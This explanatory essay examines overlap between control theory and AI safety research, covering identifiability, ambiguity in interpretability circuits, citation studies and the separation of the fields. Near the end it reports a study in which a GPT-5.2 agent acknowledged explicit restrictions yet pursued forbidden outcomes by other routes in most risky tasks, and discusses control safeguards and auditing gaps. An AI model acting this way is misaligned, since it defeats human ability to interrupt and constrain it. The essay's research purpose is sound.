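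If every recorded input to this unit lies above 0.5, the data all lie on the straight line 6u − 3, and a network with no bend fits them equally well. *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and colleagues, 2026) studies symmetries that depend on the data in this way, including some that hold only for a finite batch of examples. Its automated search found parameter symmetries in several architectures, including pretrained transformers. Data-dependent symmetries are closely related to poor excitation in system identification, because limited data leave more weight settings indistinguishable.

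Kalman's change of coordinates also reappears inside nonlinear networks. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves that, under standard conditions, two models with the same behaviour have final-layer activations related by an invertible linear map plus a constant shift. Individual activations may therefore mean different things in the two models, even when the layers contain the same information.

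### An acknowledged inheritance

Most of this later work credits the older theorems. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) cites Sussmann, Fefferman and Markel, and Albertini and Sontag. *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities* (Vlačić and Bölcskei, 2022) cites the same three lines of work in its abstract. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) cites Sussmann and still uses the control theorists' term "minimal realizations".

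The fields were in contact on this topic from the start. Hecht-Nielsen's question came from neural network research, and Helmke and Williamson (1992) used realization theory to settle the uniqueness question for a class of networks in *Rational Parametrizations of Neural Networks*, presented at a leading machine learning conference. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) notes a recent resurgence of the topic under the name "parameter symmetries", and the papers using that name still cite Sussmann. By the strict definition this is an acknowledged import, probably the clearest so far.

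### Explaining a network whose weights are known

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to reverse-engineer a trained network into an algorithm that people can understand. They usually have the weights and can record every unit's activation, so they don't face the classical problem of inferring internal structure from behaviour alone. Similarly, an operator with a gauge in each tank could tell which of the two installations they had, because after the first pour one installation has 1 litre in each tank and the other has 2 litres in one tank and none in the other.

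It is still unknown which simpler description fits the network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation meets the field's criteria. They trained very small networks on logic functions so that they could list the candidate explanations and check each one. Their first example network has two hidden layers of three units each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

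One strategy is to find a *circuit*, a part of the network that reproduces the whole network's output on its own, and then assign a logic gate to each of its units. Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits in the XOR network, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in all.

The other strategy is to start with a candidate algorithm and look for units that carry its intermediate values. For example, XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both". To test whether a unit carries "A or B", a researcher records its activation when A is true and B is false, then forces that value on the unit while both inputs are false. Under this algorithm, the output should then switch to true. Méloux and colleagues tested only two algorithms this way and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

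They then repeated the experiment with different random seeds and network sizes:

| | Median with 2 units per hidden layer | Median with 5 units per hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretations of circuits | 38 | 910,000 |
| Matches between algorithms and units | 8 | 3,700 |

No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one match. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, though the effect levelled off after four functions. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

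The counts need careful interpretation because many of the explanations differ very little. In another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list 24 interpretations of one circuit. Two of them differ only in how they label the last unit, which receives signals P and Q. One labels it "not P" and the other "Q and not P". These labels differ only when P and Q are both off, and no input to the network turns both off. A system identification specialist would call this a lack of excitation. Forcing both signals off and observing the output could distinguish between the two labels.

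### Interventions and exciting inputs

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which three circuits pass the same intervention test. An input X is 0 or 1, two units A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. To test a circuit, a researcher sets every unit outside it to 0. The circuit with A alone, the circuit with B alone and the circuit with both all reproduce the output perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because the circuits with A alone and B alone are the same size.

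If we set X to 0 and force A to 1, the real network outputs 1, but the circuit with B alone predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit with A alone in the same way, leaving only the circuit with both units. The paper also proves that, if some candidate is exactly right, adding tests can only shrink the set of explanations that fit. Adding a random signal to a feedback loop helps rule out explanations in the same way.

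But the comparison with exciting inputs has limits. An exciting input enters through the plant's normal input channel and leaves the plant unchanged, whereas forcing a unit to a value overrides part of the network's computation and may put the network in a state it would never otherwise reach. Its response then shows what the network can do, which may not be what it normally does. In some language models, researchers have also found that later components compensate when an earlier one is removed, so removing an important component seems to have no effect.

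Engineers can also check from the data whether persistent excitation holds, but interpretability researchers have no comparable test for large networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls it an open problem to find interventions that separate redundant pathways when those pathways depend on context. All 159 matches in the XOR network had passed an intervention-based test, so intervening is enough only if the interventions distinguish the candidates.

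Some methods also return explanations for networks that have learned nothing. The same paper trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, to read the sentiment of film reviews from the activations of BERT, a language model. Probes on every layer did better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on copies of BERT with random weights. The problem was the lack of a suitable baseline, which more interventions would not fix.

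### Circuits in language models

Méloux and colleagues left open whether their results would hold for larger models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) took up this question using Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, keeping the task fixed and varying the statistics of the inputs. The search returned circuits that differed in structure but were functionally interchangeable. If that is right, the structural differences are a nuisance rather than an error, much like the two sets of coordinates for the tanks.

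*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and found, by contrast, that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. The two papers varied different things, so both results can be correct. Circuits that behave differently are a more serious problem, because they cannot all be accurate accounts of the same computation. *Explanation Multiplicity* focuses on companies that file explanations with regulators, where an analyst's arbitrary choice could change the official account of how a model works.

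The evidence from a circuit also depends on the size of its components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of large components stay much the same across inputs, but are also largely the same for unrelated tasks. Circuits made of individual neurons differ between tasks, but also vary between inputs within a task. *Certified Circuits* (2026) similarly reports that replacing the examples used to find a circuit with equivalent ones can change the circuit substantially, and proposes a method with guarantees of stability. A stable circuit is easier to check, but a method can be stable because it always picks the same one of several equally good explanations.

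*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (November 2026) tested every subset of the groups of neurons that a typical demonstration would report, using pretrained models from three families. Alternative explanations were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high. Practical models therefore do have this ambiguity, but its extent varies with the question, and the enormous numbers of alternatives found in toy networks are a poor guide to it.

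### A partial restatement

The uniqueness theorems are compatible with the thousands of explanations. Sussmann's theorem concerns which tanh networks could have produced a behaviour, while Méloux and colleagues start with one known network and ask which summaries of it pass certain tests. Their main finding doesn't follow from Kalman's result or Sussmann's, so by the strict definition it is not a rediscovery. Inferring a reward from behaviour is closer to the classical problem, because the reward is hidden.

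Control engineers already knew the more general lesson, that several internal accounts can fit the same data and richer experiments can rule some of them out. Méloux and colleagues borrowed the word "identifiability" from statistics, citing a 1971 paper by the econometrician Thomas Rothenberg, and cited no work from control theory. As with shielding and performative prediction, the idea came from another neighbouring field that had its own version of it.

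The standard response to this ambiguity in control theory is to report what all the equivalent systems share. An engineer who knows only the gauge readings can state that the tanks have decay factors of 0.9 and 0.5 without claiming to know whether pipes connect them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly recommends that researchers report the whole set of explanations that fit instead of picking one arbitrarily.

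For safety work, this matters most when someone wants to remove a harmful behaviour. In the example with two copies of X, switching off either A or B alone changes nothing, so an auditor who tests one unit at a time would conclude that neither is involved. An auditor who finds and deletes a circuit that contains A but not B leaves the behaviour intact.

The weights can still reveal things that behavioural tests miss. If a ReLU unit responds only to inputs above 1,000 and every test input is below 100, the unit outputs zero throughout the tests. Its weights and bias show that the unit exists and at what input it would turn on.

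## How often it happens: the citation evidence

There appears to be no published estimate of how often machine learning safety research rediscovers results from control theory, and no published count of citations between control and machine learning venues. Studies of related questions suggest that machine learning authors mostly cite recent work, much of it from their own field, but this is consistent with either a high or a low rate of rediscovery.

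### Why the known cases don't give a rate

Four of the eight cases above include a rediscovery in the strict sense, at least of part of a result, but the overall rate may differ from 50 per cent. People studied these cases because someone had already noticed a resemblance between two literatures. The sample therefore excludes safety papers that resemble nothing in control theory, as well as rediscoveries that nobody has noticed.

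Suppose people have noticed 10 rediscoveries in a literature of 1,000 papers. If they notice half of all rediscoveries, the true number is 20, or 2 per cent of papers, but if they notice only one in 40, the true number is 400, or 40 per cent. Nobody knows which is closer, and the chance of being noticed probably varies a lot, because people are more likely to spot a rediscovery in a famous paper with readers in both fields than in an obscure one that gives an old result a new name.

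Lists of rediscoveries in other sciences have the same problem, because they leave out every idea that people discovered only once. *Re-inventing Willis* tabulates repeated discoveries, and its table suggests that "almost everything appears to be re-discovered twice". One example is the branching process, which can describe how a family line spreads or dies out. Bienaymé and Cournot described it in the 1840s, and at least six other people or groups rediscovered it between the 1870s and the 1940s.

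*Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) searched more systematically, using a computer measure of similarity to look for physics papers that reported the same discovery. This left 36,743 papers to check, so the researchers looked only at pairs with more than 300 citations, a total of 80 papers. They classed 64 of these as simultaneous discoveries, but 30 came from authors who had spread one finding over several publications. In the other 34, the authors referred to their rivals in the text, so none of them is a rediscovery in the strict sense.

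A rate also needs a denominator, and researchers don't agree on what counts as a safety paper. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, found 2,783 candidates, mostly through two databases of published research, and kept 383. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used different search terms, venues and years, and counted 2,874 papers purely about safety. Ten rediscoveries would be 2.6 per cent of the 383 papers but 0.35 per cent of the 2,874.

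Many of these papers contain nothing that a control theorist could have proved earlier. The largest group in the 2025 review deals with noisy data and outliers. A smaller cluster on safe reinforcement learning deals with stability, convergence and constraints, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh connect it directly to control theory. Rediscovery is probably much more common in that cluster than in safety research as a whole.

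### Citations between fields

*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to counting citations from machine learning to control. Its data cover 106,622 papers from 13 AI conferences between 2000 and 2024, and the subjects of the works connected to them by citation. About 20 per cent of the literature cited in general AI and machine learning papers came from engineering subjects, including control and electrical engineering. For machine learning, another 30 per cent came from statistical subjects.

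This figure may overstate the contact with control, because it doesn't separate control from the rest of engineering. It also relies on a database's subject labels instead of the venue where a paper appeared, so a paper about training robots could carry a control label even if only machine learning researchers wrote and read it. The direction of the citations isn't entirely clear either, because Li and colleagues call the literature a field cites its "knowledge output", when one would expect it to be the input.

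Even an exact count would need a benchmark to compare it with. The usual one is the number of citations expected if authors picked papers at random:

expected citations from field A to field B = (A's share of papers) × (B's share of papers) × (all citations).

A hypothetical collection contains 8,000 machine learning papers and 2,000 control papers, with 50,000 citations among them. If the citing and cited papers were chosen at random, there would be an average of 0.8 × 0.2 × 50,000 = 8,000 citations from machine learning to control. If the actual number were 800, the ratio of observed to expected citations would be 0.1.

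*How Does Research Evolve?* (Muntakim, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared actual and expected citation rates for leading conferences in machine learning, computer vision and language research. In papers from 2022 to 2024, each field cited itself about twice as often as expected. Machine learning papers cited vision papers at 0.65 times the expected rate and language papers at 0.38 times. These fields share many methods, so a much lower ratio between machine learning and control would not be surprising, nor would it prove that researchers had overlooked relevant work. Vision papers cited language papers at only 0.11 times the expected rate, and one obvious reason is that most vision papers don't study language.

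The collection contains no control theory venue. Draux, in *Fragmentation of AI research*, mapped citations among 172 research fields from 2014 to 2023. Draux published no figure for control theory, but the mapping suggests that someone could assemble the data fairly easily. For now, the main evidence of a gap is the judgement of people who know both fields, such as Vernade and colleagues.

### Two fields that do the same job

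Low citation between two fields is more suspicious when they work on the same problem. Evaluation metrics score a language model's output to find the model's weaknesses, and reward models score it to train the model. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) sampled up to 300 papers per field per year from 2021 to 2025, which gave about 10,000 citations per field per year. It counted a citation as crossing between the fields if the cited paper's title or abstract contained a signal word, such as "metric" for evaluation metrics or "reward" for reward models.

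Fewer than 10 per cent of citations crossed from one field to another. In papers about reward models, almost 40 per cent of citations were to other work in the same field. The method is crude because the word "policy" also counted as a sign of reward-model research, and many unrelated papers use it. There is also no estimate of how many citations should cross between fields.

The more useful part of the study tests whether the separation led researchers to miss useful methods. A paper introducing a benchmark for reward models had reported that difficult translations were hard to judge, and called for more sophisticated methods. Gehrmann tried a small translation metric from 2022 on the same problems. For translations from English into Chinese, it picked the better of two versions 86 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for the stronger of two much larger language models. From English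 into German, it was one point behind the better model. For translations into English, it was behind by 12 points from German and 18 from Chinese. The neglected literature therefore already contained part of the solution. Researchers could run the same kind of test for control theory by trying an omitted method on the newer paper's own problem.

### The age of references

Researchers who rarely cite old papers may miss results from the 1960s and 1970s. *Citation Amnesia* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2024) measured the age of cited work in 20 fields and some of their subfields between 1980 and 2023, using a 1 per cent sample from a database of about 240 million papers. The works cited in a machine learning paper were 9.6 years old on average, compared with 11.5 years in mathematics, 14.9 in history and 9.5 in engineering. Engineers in general therefore don't seem to cite older work than machine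 learning researchers do.

Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, looked at about 300,000 preprints from 2013 to 2022. Over that period, the average age of references fell from 10.9 to 7.6 years in machine learning and from 10.9 to 6.2 years in natural language processing (NLP). It fell similarly in general AI and computer vision, but rose slightly outside computer science.

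Earlier studies raised the concern that language researchers in particular were forgetting older work. Both papers conclude that the trend extends beyond language research, but they disagree about how far it extends and what causes it. Nguyen and Eger think it is specific to fast-moving fields such as AI, where new knowledge quickly replaces old. Wahle and colleagues found that many fields, including mathematics and psychology, had begun to cite old work less. The decline from the peak was 12.8 per cent in language research, 5.5 per cent in machine learning and 2.2 per cent on average across fields.

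Some of this disagreement may come from the samples. The preprint study includes only one mathematics category, the analysis of partial differential equations, where references grew older. References in mathematics as a whole could still have become more recent.

Growth is harder to rule out as a cause. Machine learning preprints increased about twentyfold between 2013 and 2022. In a literature that keeps growing at that pace, the average paper is about three years old, compared with about 20 years old in one growing at 5 per cent a year. An author who chose references at random would therefore cite much younger work in the faster-growing literature. Wahle and colleagues tried to correct for growth by dividing citation age by the logarithm of the number of papers, and still found a decline. But in this simple model the average age depends on the literature's growth rate, not on its size,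 so their correction doesn't rule out growth as the cause.

Neither study reports on control separately, and the age of a reference doesn't show which field it came from. Still, the engineering works that language researchers cited were only 4.1 years old on average, compared with about 13 years for mathematics. If safety researchers cite control theory in the same way, they read its recent work and seldom its founding papers. This may not matter much, because a recent survey or textbook can state a theorem from 1964 along with its conditions.

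### Safety and ethics

Two studies examine the divide between AI safety and AI ethics, which is more concerned with fairness, accountability and present harms. Roytburg and Miller filtered 102,329 papers from 12 conferences down to 6,442 on safety or ethics, then mapped who had co-written papers. They found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one community, significantly more than when they shuffled the labels at random. About 5 per cent of papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the links between the two communities.

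They chose co-authorship over citations because they consider citations a noisy sign of intellectual contact. This choice is a drawback for studying rediscovery, since people can read each other's work without writing a paper together. A paper can also leave out a theory that one of its authors knows well, as the shielding paper did with supervisory control.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to score the text of 3,555 AI ethics and AI safety papers. Each paper was scored from 1 to 4 on how seriously it discusses the other field's positions and on how far it combines the two fields' ideas. The study classed 95.4 per cent of the papers as disengaged, meaning they scored below 3 on both scales. Of the ethics papers, 75 per cent never referred to safety research, and 60 per cent of the safety papers never referred to ethics.

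The scores are less certain than these percentages suggest. The researchers scored 272 of the papers themselves and compared their scores with the model's using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.48 for the first scale and 0.38 for the second. They then read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where they found them convincing, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62 but meant that the later figures were not a fully independent check.

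Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mention the risk that one field will "rediscover" the other's concepts without citing them, but they don't count how often this happens. Most of the disengagement between the fields may be harmless. For example, a paper about defending image classifiers against attack can omit the literature on algorithmic hiring without repeating any of it.

### What a missing citation shows

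When a paper omits an earlier result, its authors may not have known about it, but there are other possibilities. Each leaves somewhat different evidence:

| Possible reason | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The authors didn't know the work | None of their other papers cite it, and they describe the problem as new |
| They thought it was common knowledge | The text names the result but gives no reference |
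| They ran out of space | A longer version of the paper cites it |
| It wasn't relevant | A specialist finds that the two results differ in substance |

Researchers probably often leave famous results uncited because they are so well known, as the hidden citations found by Meng and colleagues suggest. Anyone who checks only reference lists will therefore overcount rediscoveries. There is less evidence that researchers leave out citations to save space. Wahle and colleagues suggest that limits on reference lists in medical journals may lead authors to cite more recent work, but they didn't test this.

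Citation counts can also overstate contact between the fields. The 2020 paper on objective mismatch would count as contact, even though it didn't credit identification for control with the main idea.

### How to count rediscoveries

A direct census would avoid most of these problems, and it looks feasible. It could work like this:

1. The organisers start from a published list, such as the 1,780 safety papers in the 2026 study, and keep those that prove something. They draw 300 at random, whether or not anyone suspects a match.
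2. An editor who takes no part in the grading restates each main result in neutral notation. The editor removes the authors' names, the title and the references, and replaces words such as "plant" and "environment" with "system".
3. Two control specialists independently look for an earlier result and grade the match, from identical to merely analogous.
4. The organisers mix in some results with a known match and some without one, to see how often the specialists are wrong.
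5. Only after the grading does anyone check whether the original paper gave credit, in its references or in its text.

Hiding the authors' names matters because a specialist might judge a computer scientist's theorem more harshly than a colleague's. The test items in step 4 make it possible to correct the result for the specialists' errors. Suppose these items show that the specialists catch 80 per cent of real matches and wrongly report a match for 2 per cent of new results. If they report matches for 5 per cent of the sample, the true share is (0.05 − 0.02)/(0.80 − 0.02), or just under 4 per cent.

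With 300 papers, an observed rate of 10 per cent would have a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points. If the specialists missed nothing and found no rediscoveries, the true rate would very likely be below 1 per cent. If each specialist spent three hours per paper, the grading would take 1,800 hours, or about one person's working year.

The hardest part would be finding the right specialists. An expert on adaptive control may never have read about supervisory control, so the panel would need people from several branches. It could still miss some rediscoveries, so its count would be a minimum. Software could suggest possible matches, but a search for similar wording works worst when the two fields use different words. Because initial agreement was low in the safety and ethics study, the panel should also publish the grades its specialists give before they discuss them.

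*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that papers funded by Big Tech cite more narrowly and favour recent work more strongly, so the organisers should record who funded each paper to help show what kinds of paper the rediscoveries come from. They should also grade a sample of machine learning papers unrelated to safety, so that readers can tell whether safety research is unusual.

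The census should also have machine learning specialists grade control papers for rediscoveries of machine learning results. There is little evidence on how often this happens. The nearest example above is σ-modification, which came after ridge regression. A convenient place to start is the sessions on learning-based control at the IEEE Conference on Decision and Control. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) counts 182 papers in these sessions between 2016 and 2025.

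Authors in those sessions presumably follow machine learning more closely than most control engineers do, so the sample should also include ordinary papers from the same conference. *What is the Impact of Releasing Code with Publications?* (2023) set a precedent for the comparison by using this conference to represent control and NeurIPS, a leading conference, to represent machine learning. If 10 per cent of safety papers repeated results from control theory and 10 per cent of control papers repeated results from machine learning, we would have little reason to think that safety researchers read neighbouring fields less carefully than control engineers do.

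## Why the literatures stay apart and how that shapes research

Control engineering and AI safety share at least one early influence. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of feedback in machines and living things), warned in a 1960 essay that increasingly efficient machines might come to dominate people. *Contesting AI Safety*, published by Tech Policy Press, presents the essay as an early version of the worry that capable machines would resist human control. Today researchers in the two fields mostly use different notation, publish in different places and judge results by different standards. There is good evidence of these differences, but much less evidence that any of them causes researchers to miss older results.

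### One reactor in two notations

A control engineer models the reactor as x(t+1) = 1.2·x(t) + u(t) + w(t). A reinforcement learning researcher usually writes s′ ~ p(·|s,a), where p gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. Vernade and colleagues attribute the two styles to the fields developing separately.

The two forms can describe the same reactor, but they lead researchers to different questions. In the first, the disturbance w has its own symbol, so it is natural to ask about the worst case. Suppose w is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, and the controller halves the temperature deviation at each step. The deviation then has a standard deviation of 0.67 degrees, but a long run of disturbances near 1 can push it almost to 2 degrees. In the second form, w is absorbed into p, and the obvious calculation is an average over p. If the reactor fails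 at a deviation of 1.5 degrees, an operator could not tell from the average squared deviation of 0.44 that failure is possible.

Differences in terminology also cause searches to miss relevant work. Wei and colleagues, for example, searched for "objective mismatch" and missed the work on identification for control. But a table of equivalent terms fits on a page, so differences in terminology and notation alone are very unlikely to have kept the fields apart for decades.

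### Proofs and benchmarks

Vernade and colleagues put more weight on where each field does its experiments. Reinforcement learning developed in simulators, where a program can fail millions of times with little consequence. Their simulated Half-Cheetah robot needed about 200,000 samples before it could run. The standard objective scores only the final policy, not how the robot behaves while it learns. Control engineers work on physical plants, where the learning period may be the most dangerous part.

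The two fields value different kinds of evidence. Control engineers usually expect a certificate, a mathematical guarantee of stability or safety, while reinforcement learning researchers expect good scores on shared benchmarks. A proof covers every situation that meets its assumptions, but Rohrs and colleagues showed how easily a real machine can violate them. Benchmarks test the actual program in a limited number of situations. Even 3,000 independent test runs without a failure show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000.

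Safety research is divided in the same way. About 10 per cent of the 383 papers that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed presented theoretical algorithms with proofs, often without experiments. The algorithms that researchers did test often lacked comparable guarantees. Researchers who use benchmark scores as evidence may see little reason to cite a stability theorem, particularly one that assumes a linear system.

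### Journals, conferences and forums

Rohrs's paper on unstable adaptive controllers reached a journal only after years of argument. Few AI safety researchers would wait that long. In a 2025 Transformer article, *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluation group Apollo Research estimates that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is "like three years in the rest of the world". Many researchers instead post preprints or publish on the forum LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum.

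In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) describe how the AI safety community sustains itself, based on a study of its forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They begin with an imaginary student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, takes a job at an AI company and reads safety papers on the same forums in the evenings. Nothing on this path would lead the student to a control theory journal.

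The Alignment Forum's membership rules reinforce the pattern. According to Transformer, authors join by earning the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. In 2023 the AI professor David Krueger reported that safety researchers outside universities said they avoided machine learning venues because they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write such papers, and were busy. Researchers who found machine learning conferences too remote to bother with must have found control journals even more so. Academics also contributed to the distance, since most of them, by Krueger's account, regarded alignment as "very fringe" until recently.

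However, forums don't explain most of the rediscoveries described earlier. The papers on rewards, shielding, performative prediction and objective mismatch came from academic machine learning and passed through its usual channels. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh left forum posts out of their review, so their 383 papers overlap only partly with the work of the community that Ahmed and colleagues describe. Forum culture better explains rediscoveries in the theoretical work on agents, and perhaps in interpretability. Language researchers have complained, according to Transformer, that newcomers to interpretability "reinvent" existing methods, though those methods come from language research, not control.

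Peer review would catch a rediscovery only if a reviewer happened to know the older result. Overworked machine learning reviewers have also handed so much of the job to ChatGPT that ICML, a leading conference, expanded its ethics statement to condemn the practice. Forums can do better because they offer quick, detailed criticism. For example, a forum commenter raised the thermostat as an objection to the good regulator theorem.

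### Training and money

Engineers take years to develop the skill needed to find a Lyapunov function, but many people enter AI safety through short training programmes. Applications to the best known, MATS, have risen about twentyfold in three years, according to the publication Transformer. Newcomers tend to learn the literature their supervisors know, and some academic language researchers have moved into interpretability to meet the demand for supervisors. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe attributed this move partly to students' need for advisors and funders' need for grant recipients in a 2024 paper.

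Funding also comes from different sources. US federal agencies have shown little interest in funding alignment research, so many organisations depend on donors with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. One of these donors, Coefficient Giving, has committed more than 205 million dollars since January 2024 to groups working on transformative AI. The tutorial by Vernade and colleagues, by contrast, acknowledges public research funding from Germany, Canada and the European Union.

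Separate funders probably use different experts to assess proposals, and an expert who knows control theory might point an applicant to older work. This mechanism is plausible, but none of these accounts tests it. A study could compare researchers' reference lists before and after they changed funders.

### Meeting places

The most deliberate attempt to bring the fields together is an annual conference, Learning for Dynamics and Control, which began at MIT in 2019. It publishes its papers in the same series as several large machine learning conferences, so people in both fields can find them. Control engineers have also added sessions on learning to their main conference.

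No one appears to have published a study of whether these venues change what people read or cite. One case suggests that sharing a venue does not guarantee that researchers credit the other field's work. Lambert and colleagues presented their 2020 paper on objective mismatch at Learning for Dynamics and Control, but did not credit the main idea to work on identification for control.

Writing papers together may do more to connect the fields. Csaba Szepesvári, who helped start the work on regret in linear control, and Miroslav Krstic, a specialist in adaptive control, both worked on the 2026 tutorial. The tutorial presents a shared notation and an experiment that needed both fields' methods. It also identifies a problem that neither field has solved: how a learner can explore enough to be efficient while guaranteeing stability and safety.

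### Which problems get studied

What counts as AI safety depends on who defines it. On a simple view, any project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that this view is in tension with how safety researchers and organisations think and talk about their work. A paper on a learned braking controller would qualify under the simple view, but its authors might never call it AI safety.

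Reviews can then reinforce the separation between the literatures. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh excluded papers whose contribution applied only to a very particular domain, so they would have left out a method that worked only for car brakes. They later remark that there is relatively little research on testing physical systems in the real world. Their exclusion rule may partly explain this, because much work on physical machines is specific to one kind of machine.

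What researchers accept as evidence also affects which failures they look for. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, compares alignment research with aviation, medicine and nuclear power, where developers must show that dangerous failures are rare enough before deployment. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, nine discussed their limitations and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its central claim. Navaie coded the papers alone. Even if they were a random sample, the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28 per cent, which would still be low for a field concerned with catastrophic failures.

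System safety engineering is an example of a neighbouring literature that reached machine learning safety research late. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer, set out its best-known modern form in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). This approach treats an accident as a failure of control across a whole organisation, which can happen even if every component works as designed. Everyone responsible for safety, from a pilot to a regulator, needs accurate feedback, a sound model of the process and some way to act on the process.

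To explain the X-15 crash, an engineer analysing the adaptive controller would examine its gain and the lag in the control surfaces. An engineer using Leveson's approach would instead ask why neither the pilot nor the ground controllers had an accurate picture of the aircraft's condition. For a safety filter on a car, the second engineer would ask who updates the braking model as the tyres wear, and how that person would discover that the model was wrong. The mathematics of the filter doesn't address either problem.

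The references in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review give a rough idea of the delay. Leveson and colleagues applied the approach to drug safety in 2012, and an MIT thesis applied it to cyber security in 2014. Roel Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, which makes the connection in its title, appeared in 2022, a decade after the book. The review may have missed earlier examples.

### Two meanings of controllability

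Sometimes a shared word hides the boundary. To control engineers, *controllability* is the ability to reach any state from any other. Kalman's test for it, in a linear system x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t) with n state variables, is whether the matrix

[B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B]

has rank n, which means that its columns point in n independent directions.

The two separate tanks from earlier keep 90 and 50 per cent of their contents at each step and always receive the same amount of water. The columns are (1, 1) and (0.9, 0.5), which point in different directions, so the system is controllable. Starting with both tanks empty, the operator can get 5 litres in the first and 3 in the second by pouring 5 litres into each, then half a litre into each at the next step. If both tanks kept 90 per cent, the columns would be (1, 1) and (0.9, 0.9), which point in the same direction. Two tanks that started empty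 would then always have equal levels, whatever the operator did.

Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position: AI Safety Requires Effective Controllability*, use the word "controllable" differently, to mean that people can reliably interrupt, override, redirect or constrain an AI system while it runs. They tested an agent built on GPT-5.2 with 900 risky tasks, each of which included an explicit restriction or stop condition. The agent continued towards the forbidden outcome in 63 per cent of the tasks. Two kinds of added safeguard reduced this only to 58 and 59 per cent. The agent often acknowledged the restriction and then made progress by another route.

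Neither property implies the other. The two identical tanks fail Kalman's test, but the operator can stop pouring at any time and both will drain. An aircraft whose pilot cannot disconnect the autopilot may pass, because the test checks only whether suitable inputs exist, not who chooses them. The test also allows inputs of any size or sign. To leave more water in the second tank than in the first, the operator would have to remove some, which a tap cannot do.

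Li and colleagues cite 51 references, none of them to control engineering. They did not need the rank test, but other parts of control theory apply directly to their problem. A safeguard that blocks one action while the agent finds another route has the same weakness as the car's one-step filter, and the viability kernel corrects that weakness. They also worry that strict control will block useful work, a problem that maximally permissive supervisors address. A researcher who searched the control literature for "controllability" would find the rank test and might conclude that the field had nothing relevant.

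### Does AI safety need control theory?

Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, argues that control theory should be central to alignment research. Much of that research consists of observations about particular models, which are hard to generalise or compare, and there is no standard way to tell whether two safeguards will work together. Perrier divides an AI system into ten layers, from hardware up to society, and wants each to provide guarantees that the next can rely on. One such guarantee would limit how much a layer amplifies a change. Suppose retraining multiplies a change in a model's test results by at most 0.8, and the developers' response multiplies it by at most 1.1. The product is 0.88, which is below 1, so the loop between them is stable by the small-gain theorem.

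Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) suggest more modestly, in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, that control theory "could be leveraged" to make AI safer, particularly in physical systems. A journal on intelligent transport accepted their article. The methods fit best in transport because vehicles have positions, speeds and known obstacles.

The main objection is that language models have no agreed state or safe set, as the work on safety filters for text showed, and no known equations for how a conversation develops. Perrier rightly replies that robust and stochastic control exist to deal with uncertainty, and that even approximate models can provide useful bounds. But these methods still need a description of the uncertainty, such as a limit on the size of the disturbances. Navaie similarly argues that aviation's target of less than one catastrophic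 failure per billion flight hours has no clear meaning for alignment, which lacks long-run failure statistics, well-defined failure modes and stable dynamics. Navaie therefore borrows only the principle that worse possible failures call for stronger evidence.

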